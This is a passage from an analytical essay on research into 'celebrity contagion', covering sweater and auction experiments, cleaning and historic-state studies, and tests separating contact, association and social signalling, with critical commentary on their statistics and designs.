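- *More resale.* There is a lot of demand for the celebrity's things, so the buyer could very probably resell it.
- *Less resale.* There is very little demand for them, so resale is very unlikely.

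The question compares two sweaters that differ only in their past owners, so it directly measures how an object's history affects its value to people. Because each participant answers for both sweaters, a general dislike of used clothing lowers both answers and does not distort the result.

The table gives the effect of reading the "more" statement rather than the "less" one.

| | Admired celebrity | Despised celebrity |
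|---|---|---|
| Contact, willingness to buy | Up, F = 17.43, η² = 0.13 | Down, F = 2.69, η² = 0.02 |
| Contact, pleasantness of wearing | Up, F = 12.46, η² = 0.10 | Down, F = 12.26, η² = 0.10 |
| Resale, willingness to buy | Up, F = 8.35, η² = 0.06 | Up, F = 21.24, η² = 0.16 |

The results clearly showed the interaction that contagion predicts (F(1, 219) = 16.77, eta squared = 0.07). Better resale prospects made people more willing to buy regardless of who the owner was, as the market-demand account predicts.

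Nearly all of the evidence for that interaction comes from admired celebrities. For despised ones, the effect of contact on willingness to buy was F(1, 118) = 2.69 in Chan and colleagues' table. If contact made no difference, an effect at least that large would occur about one time in ten. (The 118 is probably another slip, since the table's other figures imply 108, but this barely changes the result.) If the groups were about equal in size, answers after the "more contact" and "less contact" statements differed by about 0.8 standard deviations for admired celebrities and about 0.3 for despised ones. With only about 110 people in the comparison for despised celebrities, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from just below zero to about 0.7, so the result doesn't show whether contact puts buyers off a despised person's sweater.

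Popular accounts omit this detail. AcaWiki's *Celebrity Contagion and the Value of Objects*, a reader-written summary, reports without qualification that purchase intent fell for negative figures as contact increased. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2011), a student newspaper, reported that a celebrity's sweater becomes more valuable if the celebrity wore it, without limiting this to celebrities people like. It quoted Bloom as saying that "physical contact with a celebrity boosts the value of an object". In this experiment, that was true for admired celebrities, but the estimated effect for despised ones was negative.

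There are at least two reasons why contact might matter less when people consider buying a despised person's sweater. Participants' willingness to buy it was probably near the bottom of the scale already, so learning that a mass murderer wore it every day could not lower it much. A buyer could also keep the sweater as a collector's piece without wearing it. The murderer's contact may make it both more disgusting and more worth having to such a buyer, and these reactions would partly cancel out. The pleasantness ratings fit this second reason better, since contact changed them about as much for despised owners as for admired ones. They also fit Nemeroff and Rozin's observation that people show more magical thinking when asked about their feelings than when asked other questions.

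For despised celebrities, information about resale changed willingness to buy far more than information about contact did (0.16 against 0.02). For admired celebrities, contact mattered more (0.13 against 0.06). This is a sensible answer to the puzzle of Kaczynski's belongings, because people may buy things they would hate to wear if somebody else will want them. It also means that calling contagion "the critical factor" is too strong. The comparison of sizes is rough because it depends on how strongly each statement was worded. A box that nobody ever opened implies almost no contact, while "very little demand" still implies some demand.

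The statements about contact also affected what participants could infer about the celebrity's taste and the sweater's cleanliness. A favorite sweater is evidence of the celebrity's taste, while a gift left in its box suggests that the celebrity didn't care about it. A fan who wants a reminder of a singer would choose the sweater she loved, even if he believed that wearing it left nothing of her in the wool. The unopened sweater is also cleaner, which would make it more pleasant to wear if the owner is repulsive. Cleanliness cannot explain the result for admired owners, because participants preferred the dirtier sweater. A better test would start with a sweater that the celebrity did wear and then remove whatever contact is supposed to have left. Newman and Bloom did this in a 2014 study by sterilizing the sweater. The study also examined auction prices, and Wilkinson reported on it for Scientific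 American in *Celebrity Auction Prices Depend on Contact and Character*.

Newman and colleagues added a check that tied the effect to contagion in another way. They reasoned that if contagion is responsible, then people who are more sensitive to it should react more to information about contact, and they found that sensitivity did change the size of the effect. Their scale for sensitivity had three statements:

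- Participants would not drink soup that someone had stirred with a used but thoroughly washed flyswatter.
- It would bother them to sleep in a hotel room where a man had died of a heart attack the night before.
- They would not eat chocolate in the shape of dog feces.

Like the fudge in 1986, the chocolate tests the law of similarity, not the law of contagion. All three statements are also about disgust, and a person who scores high may have strong reactions of many kinds, including to celebrities. The check is therefore less specific to contagion than it sounds.

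### The subliminal experiment

In the first two experiments, participants could probably guess what the researchers expected. Someone who reads that a hated man often wore a sweater, and then has to rate the sweater a second time, can see that the rating is supposed to change. The third experiment was less open to this problem because it used subliminal priming, which means showing a word or image too briefly for people to notice it, so that a related idea becomes more active in their minds. Newman and colleagues reported that activating the idea of contagion in this way changed people's willingness to buy celebrity objects. If that is correct, the idea of contagion affects what people want even when they don't know that anyone has brought it up.

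This is the weakest of the three experiments in practice. Chan and colleagues report that its effects were much smaller than those in the first two, and they chose not to repeat it unless the others held up. They also note that attempts to replicate "social" priming, in which a subtle cue is supposed to change people's judgments or behavior, have mostly been unsuccessful. Even if the result were solid, an idea that affects people after researchers activate it may have little effect on bidders at an auction, where nothing activates it.

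### The planned replication

For more than a decade, nobody seems to have published a direct replication of these experiments. Chan and colleagues, including Gilad Feldman of the University of Hong Kong, have planned one as a Registered Report. In this format, reviewers judge the questions and methods before the researchers collect any data, and acceptance does not depend on the results. Chambers, who handled the submission, announced its acceptance in principle on May 20, 2025. No results appear to have come out as of early December 2026. The plan has a results section with tables and graphs, but the researchers filled it with randomly generated answers to show how they would present their analysis, so those numbers are not evidence of a failed replication.

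The researchers plan to recruit 1,200 Americans through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They calculated that 344 people would be enough to detect the smallest of the key effects from 2011. Because first reports of an effect often exaggerate it, they instead followed a rule of thumb and multiplied the largest original sample, 455, by 2.5. Each participant will complete versions of both the first and second experiments, in random order. The replication will count as successful if both experiments give results in the same direction as the originals, and as mixed if only one does.

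The sample is less adequate for testing the weakest of the original results. The second experiment divides 1,200 people among eight groups of about 150, so the test of whether contact makes a despised person's sweater less attractive to buyers uses about 300 people. The chance of detecting this effect is roughly three in four if it is as large as the 2011 estimate, and lower if that estimate was too high. A null result would therefore not be strong evidence that the effect is absent.

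The four reviewers disagreed about whether the replication was worth doing. Saleh Shuqair recommended against it because few later papers had followed up on celebrity contagion specifically. Miguel Vadillo asked whether there was any reason to doubt the original. In Peer Community in Registered Reports' *Reply to PCIRR S1 decision letter reviews*, the researchers answered that they were not questioning the original, but that one sample at one time is never enough to settle a question. This is a good enough reason to replicate a paper, especially one that other researchers had cited 388 times by July 2024.

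Susanne Adler thought it odd that the researchers would not exclude inattentive participants. They replied that any cutoff, such as a minimum time of two minutes, is arbitrary, and that choosing one after seeing the data would give them too much freedom over the result. Both concerns are reasonable. Careless answers add noise, which makes real effects look smaller, so keeping them in makes a failure harder to interpret. As a compromise, if the first analysis fails, the plan includes a second one that excludes participants who failed the checks and uses a stricter significance threshold (.005 instead of .05).

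Deer remarked that a different design could separate association from contagion more cleanly, but he thought the original method was fine for a replication. The researchers kept that method because a close replication requires it, and they may take up his suggestion when they discuss their results. A successful replication would therefore show that the 2011 pattern is reliable, but it would not rule out the alternative explanations. Participants again choose their own celebrities, so one person's "despised" celebrity may be a serial killer and another's a politician from an opposing party. Deer suggested using a fixed list in future work, and the researchers promised to describe whom participants named.

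The replication adds one question, which may help clarify the role of association. Other studies suggest that contagion-like effects can occur without touch. Early copies of the Beatles' *White Album*, for instance, sell for more than later ones, although a low serial number does not mean that any of the Beatles handled the record. Chan and colleagues therefore wanted to compare the desire for physical contact with the desire for non-physical contact. They first planned to ask how much participants would like to meet the person, but Adler pointed out that people who meet often shake hands, so the question now asks about a video call. The researchers expect the answers to follow the same pattern as for hugs and handshakes. If they do, the hug question probably measures how much people want to be in someone's company, and Newman and colleagues' main evidence in the first experiment would have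 little to do with touch.

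## What sterilization takes away

Sterilizing a film star's sweater removes only what her body left on the wool. She still owned it and wore it, she is as famous as before, and the sweater will remind fans of the same films. If people then offer less for it, part of its value must have depended on that residue, since neither her fame nor the memories she evokes can easily explain the loss. The 2011 experiment, which compared a favorite sweater with an unopened gift, isolated contact less well than sterilization does.

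Sterilizing a sweater also distinguishes contagion from hygiene as explanations, at least when the owner is admired. After sterilizing, an admired person's sweater should gain value if people care about hygiene and lose value if they care about contagion. A despised person's sweater should gain value under either explanation.

### Bids before and after

Newman and Bloom tested these predictions in the follow-up experiment in *Physical contact influences how much people pay at celebrity auctions*. They asked 435 people how much they would bid for a sweater that had belonged to a famous person they either admired or despised. Smithsonian magazine's *Science Explores Our Magical Belief in the Power of Celebrity* describes three things that could then happen to the sweater and how much each changed the bids.

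| What happens to the sweater | What this should remove | Admired owner | Despised owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professional sterilizes it | Whatever contact left behind | −14.5% | +17.2% |
| Handlers move it to the auction house | Perhaps some of the owner's touch, overlaid by theirs | Almost no change | +9.4% |
| The buyer may never resell it | Resale value | −8.9% | A similar fall |

Sterilizing a sweater lowered bids if its owner was a beloved celebrity and raised them if the owner was disliked, as contagion predicts. The researchers concluded from the lower bids that association cannot be the whole explanation (Yale Daily News, 2014). This seems right, because a sterile sweater should remind a fan of the star about as well as an unwashed one. Sterilizing might remove a reminder such as the smell of perfume, but few fans would recognize a star's perfume.

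According to domain-b's *Celebrity touch raises auction prices* (2014), participants made a bid and then said whether they would change it. Each person's first bid was the baseline for the second, so differences in wealth or interest did not matter. But asking "would your bid change if someone sterilized it?" suggests that it should. Still, participants who wanted to be helpful could not easily have guessed which way to change their bids on an admired owner's belongings, since cleaning normally makes used clothes more attractive.

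The drop in bids for admired owners' objects is also fairly small. Suppose a fan values an ordinary used sweater at $20 and bids $200 for the star's. Sterilizing lowers the bid by 14.5%, to $171, so the premium for the star's ownership falls from $180 to $151, about 84% of its original size. The remaining premium might come from association, resale value, an interest in history, or an essence that sterilizing does not remove. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, so it shows that people care about something removable, but not that this is the main reason for high bids.

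Smithsonian magazine compared the effects of sterilizing the sweater (14.5%) and banning its resale (8.9%), and inferred that participants cared more about the essence than about the sweater's monetary value. But the two effects may overlap, because a buyer who doesn't mind sterilization but expects other collectors to dislike it will also bid less for the sterile sweater. Newman and Bloom could have checked this by testing whether sterilizing still lowers bids for a sweater that can't be resold. If it does, other collectors' tastes are not the reason.

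The 17.2% rise for despised owners is some evidence that contact with them matters, which was missing in 2011, when information about contact barely changed people's willingness to buy a despised person's sweater. But concerns about hygiene would also produce this rise. The change may also be small in dollars: on a $10 bid for a despised person's sweater, 17.2% is $1.72.

Oddly, moving the despised person's sweater raised bids more than half as much as sterilizing it, although moving a sweater doesn't clean it. Smithsonian magazine took this to mean that a despised celebrity's essence is much easier to remove. That would be surprising, because negative contagion was strong and lasting in the earlier sweater studies. Part of the rise may have occurred because bids started near zero and had little room to fall, though the resale ban did lower them. Or people may have liked having an auction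 house between themselves and someone they despise.

A sweater from an ordinary stranger would have helped to interpret both results. If sterilizing had also raised bids for that sweater by 17%, hygiene alone could explain the rise for despised owners. The fall for admired owners would then be stronger evidence of contagion, because the loss of contact with the owner would have had to outweigh the benefit of a clean sweater.

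### Washing, unraveling and Mother Teresa

The sterilization test assumes that people imagine the essence as something that sterilizing can destroy. Nemeroff and Rozin investigated this assumption in a 1994 interview study. They reasoned that the treatments that make an object acceptable again show what people think is wrong with it. By the same reasoning, someone who refuses a stained shirt after any amount of washing must be worried about something other than the stain.

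Thirty-six people imagined various sources touching objects such as a sweater, then rated how they would feel about wearing the sweater after different treatments. The sources were people (a lover, a good person, an enemy, an evil person), illnesses (hepatitis and AIDS) and dog feces. Physical treatments, such as sterilizing, act on whatever is on the wool. Symbolic treatments, such as unraveling or gashing the sweater, change it without cleaning it. For a "spiritual" treatment, participants imagined Mother Teresa, the Catholic nun known for her work among the poor, wearing Hitler's sweater to cancel his influence with hers.

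Nemeroff and Rozin compared the answers with five models of what the source leaves behind. The last column of the table gives the treatment that should work best under each model.

| Model | What is wrong with the sweater | What should put it right |
|---|---|---|
| Germ | Something living is on it | Killing it |
| Residue | Lifeless traces, such as sweat, are on it | Washing them off |
| Association | It brings the source to mind | Changing how it looks |
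| Symbolic interaction | Wearing it makes a statement, such as support for Hitler | Changing what the act means |
| Spiritual essence | The source's "soul-stuff" is in it | Contact with someone of the opposite character |

*Contamination, association, or social communication* (Fedotova and Rozin, 2018) uses the example of a sweater reknitted into a scarf to distinguish association from material residue. The scarf no longer looks like the sweater, so it should remind people less of the person who wore it, but any residue is still in the wool. Washing the sweater removes the residue without changing its appearance.

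On average, the residue model fitted the illnesses and the feces best. It fitted even hepatitis and AIDS better than the germ model did, which suggests that participants thought of infection as a kind of dirt rather than as something alive. The three nonphysical models fitted the personal sources better, including all the positive ones. Nemeroff and Rozin concluded that people have at least two broad ideas of contagious essence. One is a material residue that washing largely removes. The other is a spiritual taint, or a blessing when the source is good, that is very hard to erase. Washing reduces it much less, and contact with a person of the opposite valence works best against it.

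The evidence that contact leaves a physical residue is stronger than the evidence that it transfers a nonphysical essence. Participants accepted a sweater that had touched feces more readily after someone washed it, and neither association nor symbolism explains that well. Reactions to personal sources fit all three nonphysical models better than the physical ones, but only one of the three involves anything passing into the sweater. If washing Hitler's sweater doesn't help, the reason may be that his essence is still in it, or only that it is still his sweater.

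Having Mother Teresa wear the sweater does not settle the question either. Under the spiritual model, her goodness offsets the previous wearer's evil. Under the association account, her wearing it adds a pleasanter association, and pairing a disliked thing with a liked one can weaken the dislike, an effect psychologists call counterconditioning. A better test would compare her wearing the sweater with a pairing that involves no touch, such as keeping it for a year in a glass case beside her portrait. If wearing reduces the dislike much more than the portrait does, contact matters.

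About two-thirds of participants followed the average pattern, treating contagion from illness as a material residue and contagion from people as a spiritual essence. One-sixth used a spiritual model for every source, and another sixth used a material model. Each of these smaller groups had only six of the 36 participants, so its true share could be anywhere from about 7% to about a third. Still, Fedotova and Rozin note that cleaning helped for some people even when the source was personal or moral. A preference model that assumes one kind of essence for everybody would be wrong about a substantial minority.

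These results also complicate the sterilization experiment. If most people think of a film star's essence as spiritual, sterilizing an object should remove little of it, and a fall in value of only 14.5% is about what we would expect. The fall would then understate contagion, since some of the remaining premium would also come from essence. But association predicts a remaining premium equally well, so this reading makes contagion harder to measure without making it more likely. The theory also becomes impossible to refute if a fall in value counts as evidence of contagion and the absence of a fall counts as evidence of a spiritual kind of contagion.

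Institutions sometimes act as if washing were not enough. Fedotova and Rozin mention that the Canadian Armed Forces burned the uniform of a convicted serial killer and rapist instead of reissuing his equipment as usual. In other cases, people demolished houses where murders had happened and crushed the rubble. The army could have laundered the uniform, so fear of dirt was hardly the reason for burning it. However, the army would also have had to justify reissuing the uniform to the soldier who received it and to the press.

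### Objects rebuilt from new parts

Washing removes something from an object but leaves the object itself in place. Researchers can also replace the object bit by bit. Marchak's 2016 University of British Columbia dissertation, *Children's and adults' understanding of the persistence of individual artifacts*, used a version of an old philosophical puzzle, the ship of Theseus. In the puzzle, someone replaces a ship's parts one at a time until none of the originals remain, then reassembles the old parts into a second ship. The first ship has the unbroken history and the second has the original material, and philosophers have argued for centuries about which is the original.

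Replacing an object's parts one by one helps distinguish two ideas of contagion, one in which an essence behaves like a germ and one in which it behaves like a residue. Suppose a famous writer owned a wooden chair, and a carpenter replaces a leg, then the seat, then the back, until no original parts remain. If the essence spreads like a germ, the new leg catches it from the old seat, the new seat catches it from the new leg, and the finished chair is as infected as the original. If the essence is more like sweat soaked into the wood, it leaves with the old parts.

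Marchak and Hall (2017), in *Transforming Celebrity Objects*, found that people placed extra value on a celebrity's altered possession only if it consisted of parts or material the celebrity had touched directly. They concluded that people think of the celebrity's essence as a residue that does not spread to new parts. In the example of the writer's chair, the one reassembled from the old wood keeps the extra value, while the one that stayed in the study but had its parts replaced loses it.

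This limits the law of contagion. "Once in contact, always in contact" is usually meant to cover indirect contact too, and Nemeroff and Rozin allow for an intermediate object that carries the essence from a source to a target. The old seat is such an object, but it apparently carries nothing to the new leg. People may think differently about negative sources, since disease does spread from one thing to another, so the study would be worth repeating with a hated owner.

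Marchak also found that a celebrity's ownership raised people's estimates of an object's lasting worth but did not change their judgments about whether it was still the same object. So a famous owner did not make the touched parts more valuable by leading participants to see them as the "real" chair.

Neither finding proves that people believe in a residue. A collector may want the actual wood a writer sat on because it was there when she wrote her novels, without supposing that anything of her soaked in. Marchak and Hall also found that people valued a celebrity's possession less if someone had merely taken it apart and put the same parts back together. Taking an object apart doesn't remove sweat, so something else must have lowered the value.

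### Soot, oil and ancient statues

In 1971 the London Bridge of 1831 reopened at Lake Havasu in Arizona, and its new owners were soon upset that the desert climate was cleaning off the soot. One city official thought that much of London's heritage was in that soot. Levene, Hu and Friedman open *The glow of grime* (2019) with this story and note that it raises a problem for the sterilization experiments. People valued the bridge, but not because some admired person had touched it. If cleaning lowers the value of things like this, then a fall in value after cleaning is not by itself a sign of contagion.

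They tested the idea in five experiments with 1,019 American adults recruited online. In the first, 182 people read about a spoon and a scarf that an auction house was about to sell. The objects were valuable either for their age or for a rare material. Participants rated how their value would change, from −3 (greatly decreases) to 3 (greatly increases), if a worker sterilized them without damaging them or just stored them for a month.

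| | Sterilized | Stored for a month |
|---|---|---|
| Valuable because old | −0.47 | +0.43 |
| Valuable because of rare material | +0.50 | +0.46 |

Sterilizing lowered the value of old objects and raised the value of rare ones. The old objects fell by half a point on a seven-point scale, which is modest, but the fall is nearly a whole point compared with storage. The rare objects are a useful control because their gain shows that participants did not simply see sterilizing as risky or unpleasant. The spoon and the scarf had no famous owner, so celebrity contagion cannot explain the fall.

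The next two experiments tested what kind of dirt matters. In one, 98 people read about Roman military equipment with a mark on each item, such as blood on a helmet. Removing the blood lowered the helmet's value if a soldier had bled on it in battle (−1.67), but raised it if a modern explorer had cut his finger while handling it (+0.68). In the other, 246 people considered an ancient temple statue with an oily coating. Removing the coating lowered the statue's value by about the same amount whether priests had rubbed the oil on (−1.59), temple lamps had deposited it (−1.56) or it had drifted over from fires in a nearby market (−1.25). Removing a coating left by modern exhaust fumes raised the value (+1.17). The age of the dirt thus mattered much more than its connection with the temple rituals, which mattered little, if at all.

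Levene and colleagues considered two explanations. Under the "dirt adds value" account, old dirt is part of an object's history and valuable in itself, so removing it lowers the object's value. Under the historic-state account, an object is worth most as it was in the period that made it special, and any modern interference reduces its value. If an object was cleaned in antiquity, the loss of dirt lowers its value under the first account but not under the second, because being clean is part of its historic state.

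The last two experiments used statues belonging to an invented ancient people, the Midorians. In the fourth, 291 people compared two identical statues, one dirty and one cleaned, and rated which was more valuable on a scale where 3 meant definitely the dirty one. They preferred the dirty statue whether the cleaners were the Midorians (1.13), other ancient people (1.51) or modern explorers (1.63). This supports the idea that dirt adds value. In the fifth, 202 people priced four statues at between $50,000 and $90,000 each. One was dirty, one had been cleaned by the Midorians, one by another ancient tribe and one by present-day archaeologists. People valued the statue cleaned by archaeologists less than the other three, and valued the dirty statue no more than the two cleaned by ancient people. This supports the historic-state account.

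Levene and colleagues could only guess why the two experiments had conflicting results. People may think differently about prices than about value in general, or differently when they compare two things than when they rate each on its own. The researchers gave more weight to the fifth experiment, which was preregistered and was more sensitive because each participant judged every statue.

The conflict over the historic state is smaller than it first appears. In the fourth experiment too, the dirty statue's advantage was largest when modern explorers had cleaned the other statue and smallest when the Midorians had. The published averages and standard deviations imply that a difference of that size between those two groups would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. This is only suggestive, because there are three pairs of groups to compare and the test across all of them missed significance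 (p = .083). The results still conflict on whether ancient dirt adds any value by itself. The fifth experiment is not clearly the better guide, because people who see four statues that differ only in who cleaned them, and when, can tell that their answers are supposed to depend on it.

Under the historic-state account, a star's sweater is worth most as she left it. Bids fall when an auction house sterilizes the sweater because this changes it from that state, so the account doesn't need an essence to explain the drop. Unlike the residue theory, it also explains why taking a celebrity's possession apart and reassembling it lowers its value. It can also explain why only the original parts kept their value, since replacement parts were never in the historic state.

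The wish to keep an object in its historic state does not explain the result for despised owners. A hated man's sweater is also a piece of history, so sterilizing it should lower bids or leave them unchanged, but bids rose by 17.2%. Someone who rejects contagion therefore needs two explanations, historic state for admired owners and hygiene for despised ones, while contagion would explain both results. This favors contagion only slightly, because both of the other motives are common and the preference for historic state has now appeared with objects that no celebrity ever touched.

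Much of what Levene and colleagues found also has a simpler explanation. They mention the television program *Antiques Roadshow*, where sellers often learn that they have lowered the price of an antique by cleaning it. Many participants may know that cleaning lowers the price and have reported what they thought an auction would pay, not how much they themselves wanted the object. Most of Levene's questions were about an object's "value", whereas Newman and Bloom asked people for their own bids. Beliefs about cleaning antiques could still have affected those bids if participants applied them to memorabilia.

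### Who did the laundry

Neither Newman and Bloom nor Levene and colleagues compared cleaning by a famous owner with cleaning by an auction house, but their designs suggest that this comparison would separate the two accounts for sweaters, as the fifth experiment did for statues.

Suppose an admired singer wore three identical sweaters equally often. The first has not been washed since she last wore it. The second went to a laundry while she still owned it and came back in a sealed bag that she never opened. The auction house received the third unwashed and sent it to the same laundry. The second and third sweaters are now physically the same. The sealed bag matters because if the singer had touched the second sweater after it was washed, contagion would also predict that it is worth more than the third.

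| If bids depend on | Washed while she owned it | Washed by the auction house |
|---|---|---|
| A material residue | Lower than unwashed | Lower by the same amount |
| The historic state | About the same as unwashed | Lower |
| A spiritual essence | About the same | About the same |
| Association | About the same | About the same |
| Hygiene | Higher | Higher by the same amount |

The test can also separate the two effects when both contribute. Suppose people bid $200 for the unwashed sweater, $190 for one washed while she owned it and $171 for one washed by the auction house. (Only the ratio of the first figure to the last comes from the real experiment.) The first $10 of the fall would come from removing what she left on the wool and the other $19 from interfering with the sweater afterwards, so most of the 14.5% fall would have little to do with contagion.

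Three additions to the test would make its results clearer. Including a stranger's sweater would show how much people pay for cleanliness alone, which could otherwise hide a small drop in bids from lost residue. Including a despised owner's sweater would show whether washing raises bids by more than it does for the stranger's, as it should if contagion matters but not if only hygiene does. Banning resale of every sweater would stop participants from bidding based on what they think collectors want. Because the fourth and fifth statue experiments got different results with different kinds of question, it would also help to have some participants bid on each sweater and others choose between two. The test still could not distinguish a spiritual essence from association, since washing should affect neither.

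The historic state may matter here. People usually wash a sweater before they put it away, so the star's sweater in Newman and Bloom's experiment had probably been washed many times, quite possibly even after she last wore it. Participants who considered this should have expected sterilizing to remove very little of her. Participants lowered their bids anyway, either because they did not think of her laundry or because they minded the auction house's cleaning more than hers.

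## Transfer, reminder or social signal

Washing an object can't show whether people are reacting to a spiritual essence passed on by touch or to a reminder of the person, so a test needs objects for which the two explanations predict different reactions. Fedotova and Rozin used such objects in the first of three studies. They also tested a third explanation, that people refuse a hated man's shirt because of what wearing it would signal about them.

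### The two rival accounts

The association account explains contagion through ordinary learning alone, in which people come to dislike a neutral thing when it is paired with something they dislike. On this view, people dislike recycled water that is chemically the same as spring water because they cannot help thinking of sewage.

Association is also hard to rule out as an explanation, because contact always gives people a reason to link two things. Experimenters can create an association without contact, but most experiments that vary contact also vary association. Fedotova and Rozin's main objection is that learned associations normally fade, or weaken when the object is paired with something pleasant, whereas aversion to contaminated things often lasts. But the wording of the question in most of these studies reminds participants of the link, as when they are asked to rate "the sweater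 Hitler wore".

Under the social-communication account, people seek or avoid an object because of what handling it signals about them. Wearing Hitler's sweater might look like approval of him, and refusing it shows rejection. Refusing juice that a cockroach has touched can similarly show normal standards of hygiene. Many contagion studies ask people to imagine acting in private, which seems to remove this motive. But some psychologists think that people also perform for an imagined audience, or for themselves. Someone alone may refuse the sweater because he doesn't want to be a person who would wear it.

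### Hitler's dictionary

Fedotova and Rozin's first study gave 131 American adults four pairs of items. In each pair, one item had touched something bad, and the other had not but was meant to be a stronger reminder of it. Participants said which item reminded them more of the source, and then which they would rather hold, wear or drink. In each row below, the remaining participants had no preference.

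| Touched item | Untouched item | Untouched item is the stronger reminder | Prefer the untouched item | Prefer the touched item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English dictionary that Hitler owned and used | New copy of *Mein Kampf* | 68.7% | 47.3% | 42.7% |
| Laundered blanket from an al-Qaeda cell | New blanket that looks like al-Qaeda's flag | 58.8% | 59.5% | 20.6% |
| Water recycled from human waste | Bottled water in a new urine-collection cup | 38.9% | 68.7% | 22.9% |
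| Juice after a dip from a sterilized cockroach | Sealed juice with a cockroach on the label | 15.3% | 92.4% | 5.3% |

If association alone explained people's choices, they would avoid whichever item reminded them more of the source. Yet of the 62 people who would rather hold *Mein Kampf*, 39 (63%) had just said that it was the stronger reminder of Hitler. The corresponding shares were 51% for the flag blanket and 30% for the urine cup, whereas association alone predicts shares close to zero. The cockroach pair can't distinguish the two accounts, because most people found the dipped juice the stronger reminder, so both accounts predict that people would avoid it.

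This is a good argument against association as the only cause, but it can't show how much contact matters compared with association. Fedotova and Rozin point out that the result depends on which two objects are compared. They expect nearly everyone to prefer a restaurant plate that once served Hitler to a copy of *Mein Kampf*, and to mind his favorite shirt more than a blurry photograph of him. The results for the dictionary and the book differed by only six people, which could easily be chance. *Contamination without contact* therefore overstates this result by describing it as less aversion to the book than to the dictionary.

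In the same counts, people who found an item the stronger reminder were less willing to touch it, as the association account predicts, though many chose it anyway. Of the 77 people who found the flag blanket the stronger reminder, 52% preferred it, compared with 70% of the other 54. For the urine cup, the figures were 53% and 79%. Both gaps are hard to attribute to chance. For *Mein Kampf*, the gap ran the same way (43% against 56%) but was small enough to be due to chance.

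The pairs are also weak because every untouched item was new and every touched item was used or treated. In the 1994 sweater study, even a healthy stranger's sweater scored 20 points below a new one. Some people may have chosen the flag blanket because nobody had slept under it, and a comparison with a used blanket from an ordinary family would have shown how many. The questions also measured how strongly an item reminded people of its source, but not how unpleasant the reminder was. *Mein Kampf* might make someone think of a history lesson, while the dictionary might make them think of Hitler's fingers on the page.

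### Does touching make a stronger link?

The second study tested whether contact helps people form associations. If contagion is a form of association, and contagion depends on touch, then touch should strengthen the association between two things.

In an online experiment, 194 people viewed 24 photographs of paired objects, such as a teddy bear and a lemon, for four seconds each. They thought their task was to count the edible objects. After a short arithmetic task, they saw one object from each pair and picked its partner from a list of ten. Each person saw six pairs in each of four arrangements, so guessing would average 0.6 correct out of 6 for each arrangement.

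| Arrangement | Average correct out of 6 |
|---|---|
| 12 inches apart | 2.38 |
| 2 inches apart | 2.35 |
| Just touching | 2.39 |
| Interacting (for example, a belt wound around a pineapple) | 2.70 |

Touching objects were no easier to remember together than objects a foot apart, but interacting objects were easier. A reviewer of the paper pointed out that this is a problem for its argument. A man who wears a sweater for years does more than touch it, and a cockroach dipped in juice interacts with the juice. If typical cases of contagion are more like the interacting belt and pineapple, the study shows that they do produce stronger associations.

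Fedotova and Rozin reply that the amount of contact should matter for memory but barely matters for contagion. Their reply relies on dose insensitivity, for which the evidence is thin. A more basic problem is that the teddy bear test measured memory, while the association account concerns how people feel when they think of Hitler. People in contagion studies don't need help remembering that the sweater was his, because the researcher has just told them.

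### Gloves in private

The third study is the most informative, because it varied the amount of contact without changing the object. Fedotova and Rozin asked 156 undergraduates to imagine a freshly laundered undershirt that someone had worn for three years. Half imagined holding it and half imagined ripping it up. Each student rated the experience with bare hands and with latex gloves, on a scale from −100 to +100. They were all asked to suppose that nobody would ever find out and that they could never talk about it.

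The table gives the rating with gloves minus the rating with bare hands, so a higher number is a stronger preference for gloves.

| Who had worn the shirt | Holding it | Ripping it up |
|---|---|---|
| Adolf Hitler | 10.3 | 16.9 |
| A convicted child molester | 11.6 | 26.0 |
| Martin Luther King Jr. | 3.9 | −2.2 |
| A firefighter who had saved several lives | 2.8 | −1.1 |

People wanted gloves for the shirts of the two bad men and had no clear preference either way for the other two. Gloves do not make a shirt less of a reminder, so association does not easily explain this result. Neither does hygiene, since all four men had worn their shirts for equally long and all the shirts had been washed.

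Ripping was the test of social communication. Tearing up Hitler's shirt already makes it plain what one thinks of him, so gloves should add little to the message and people should want them less. They didn't. For Hitler's shirt the preference did not change significantly, and for the child molester's it more than doubled. (The paper gives an F of 0.005 for the interaction in the Hitler and King comparison, which must be a slip, since the averages imply about 2.2. That is still not significant.)

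Fedotova and Rozin suggest that people wanted gloves more for ripping because ripping involves more contact. That is sensible, but it fits poorly with contagion theory, in which a little contact is supposed to be as bad as a lot. They also concede that having one way to express rejection may not reduce the wish for another. Someone expressing rejection to himself might enjoy both tearing up the shirt and putting on gloves to do it. So the result counts against the simple version of social communication, in which refusing is a message to onlookers, but does little to weaken the version in which the message is to oneself, which seems hard to refute.

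The results for the two good men's shirts are a problem for positive contagion. If admirers want something of King to pass to them, bare hands should score higher than gloves. Fedotova and Rozin offer several explanations: good essence may be spiritual and pass through latex, distaste for a stranger's body may cancel the attraction, or the wish to touch an admired person's things may have little to do with acquiring anything. The study gives no reason to prefer one of these over the others. The glove experiment therefore supports transfer for hated people but does not support it for admired people, whose belongings are the ones that fetch high prices at auction.

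### Near the source

The results with gloves suggest that touch matters, but several experiments have found similar reactions without physical contact. Kim and Kim (2011), in *A proximity effect in adults’ contamination intuitions*, had 30 undergraduates read about three coworkers. One drove to work. Another walked and stopped to rest outside an abandoned building with his headphones on. The third was inside the building, torturing and killing people. The students then rated how pleasant it would be to wear each man's sweater after it had been thoroughly washed. A companion story featured a passenger vomiting into a bag on a plane and used apples instead of sweaters.

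Averaged over the two stories, the murderer's or sick passenger's object scored −60.8, the nearby coworker's −15.6 and the distant coworker's +16.5. Ten other students all agreed that no particles could have reached either innocent coworker's object. In a second experiment, 40 students read before every rating that no particles of the contaminant had touched the object. The nearby object still scored lower than the distant one, but the gap fell from 32 points to 16, and the nearby object scored +13.1. Part of the original gap may therefore have come from doubt about particles. Touch still made a much larger difference than nearness, since the murderer's or sick passenger's object scored 58 points below the nearby coworker's.

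Kim and Kim suspect that people stretch what they know about airborne germs to cases where it can't apply. They also allow that people may dislike the neutral object only because it appears in the same story as something horrible, which is the association account. Their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. In a study of coffee mugs that they mention, people preferred to choose from a group spaced ten inches apart when one mug had a faulty lid, and from a group packed an inch apart when one mug held a gift coupon. A coupon has no germs or essence to pass on, so the effect of distance doesn't seem specific to germs.

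### Made by a murderer

In *Contamination without contact* (2016), Olga Stavrova, George Newman and two colleagues argued that a person's moral character passes into things he designs, even if he never handles or goes near them. They called this intention-based contagion. In one experiment, 401 people imagined finding a coat they liked and then learning something about a local artist who had either worn or designed it. The table gives the difference in how much people valued the coat, on a 9-point scale, when the artist was good rather than evil, or healthy rather than ill.

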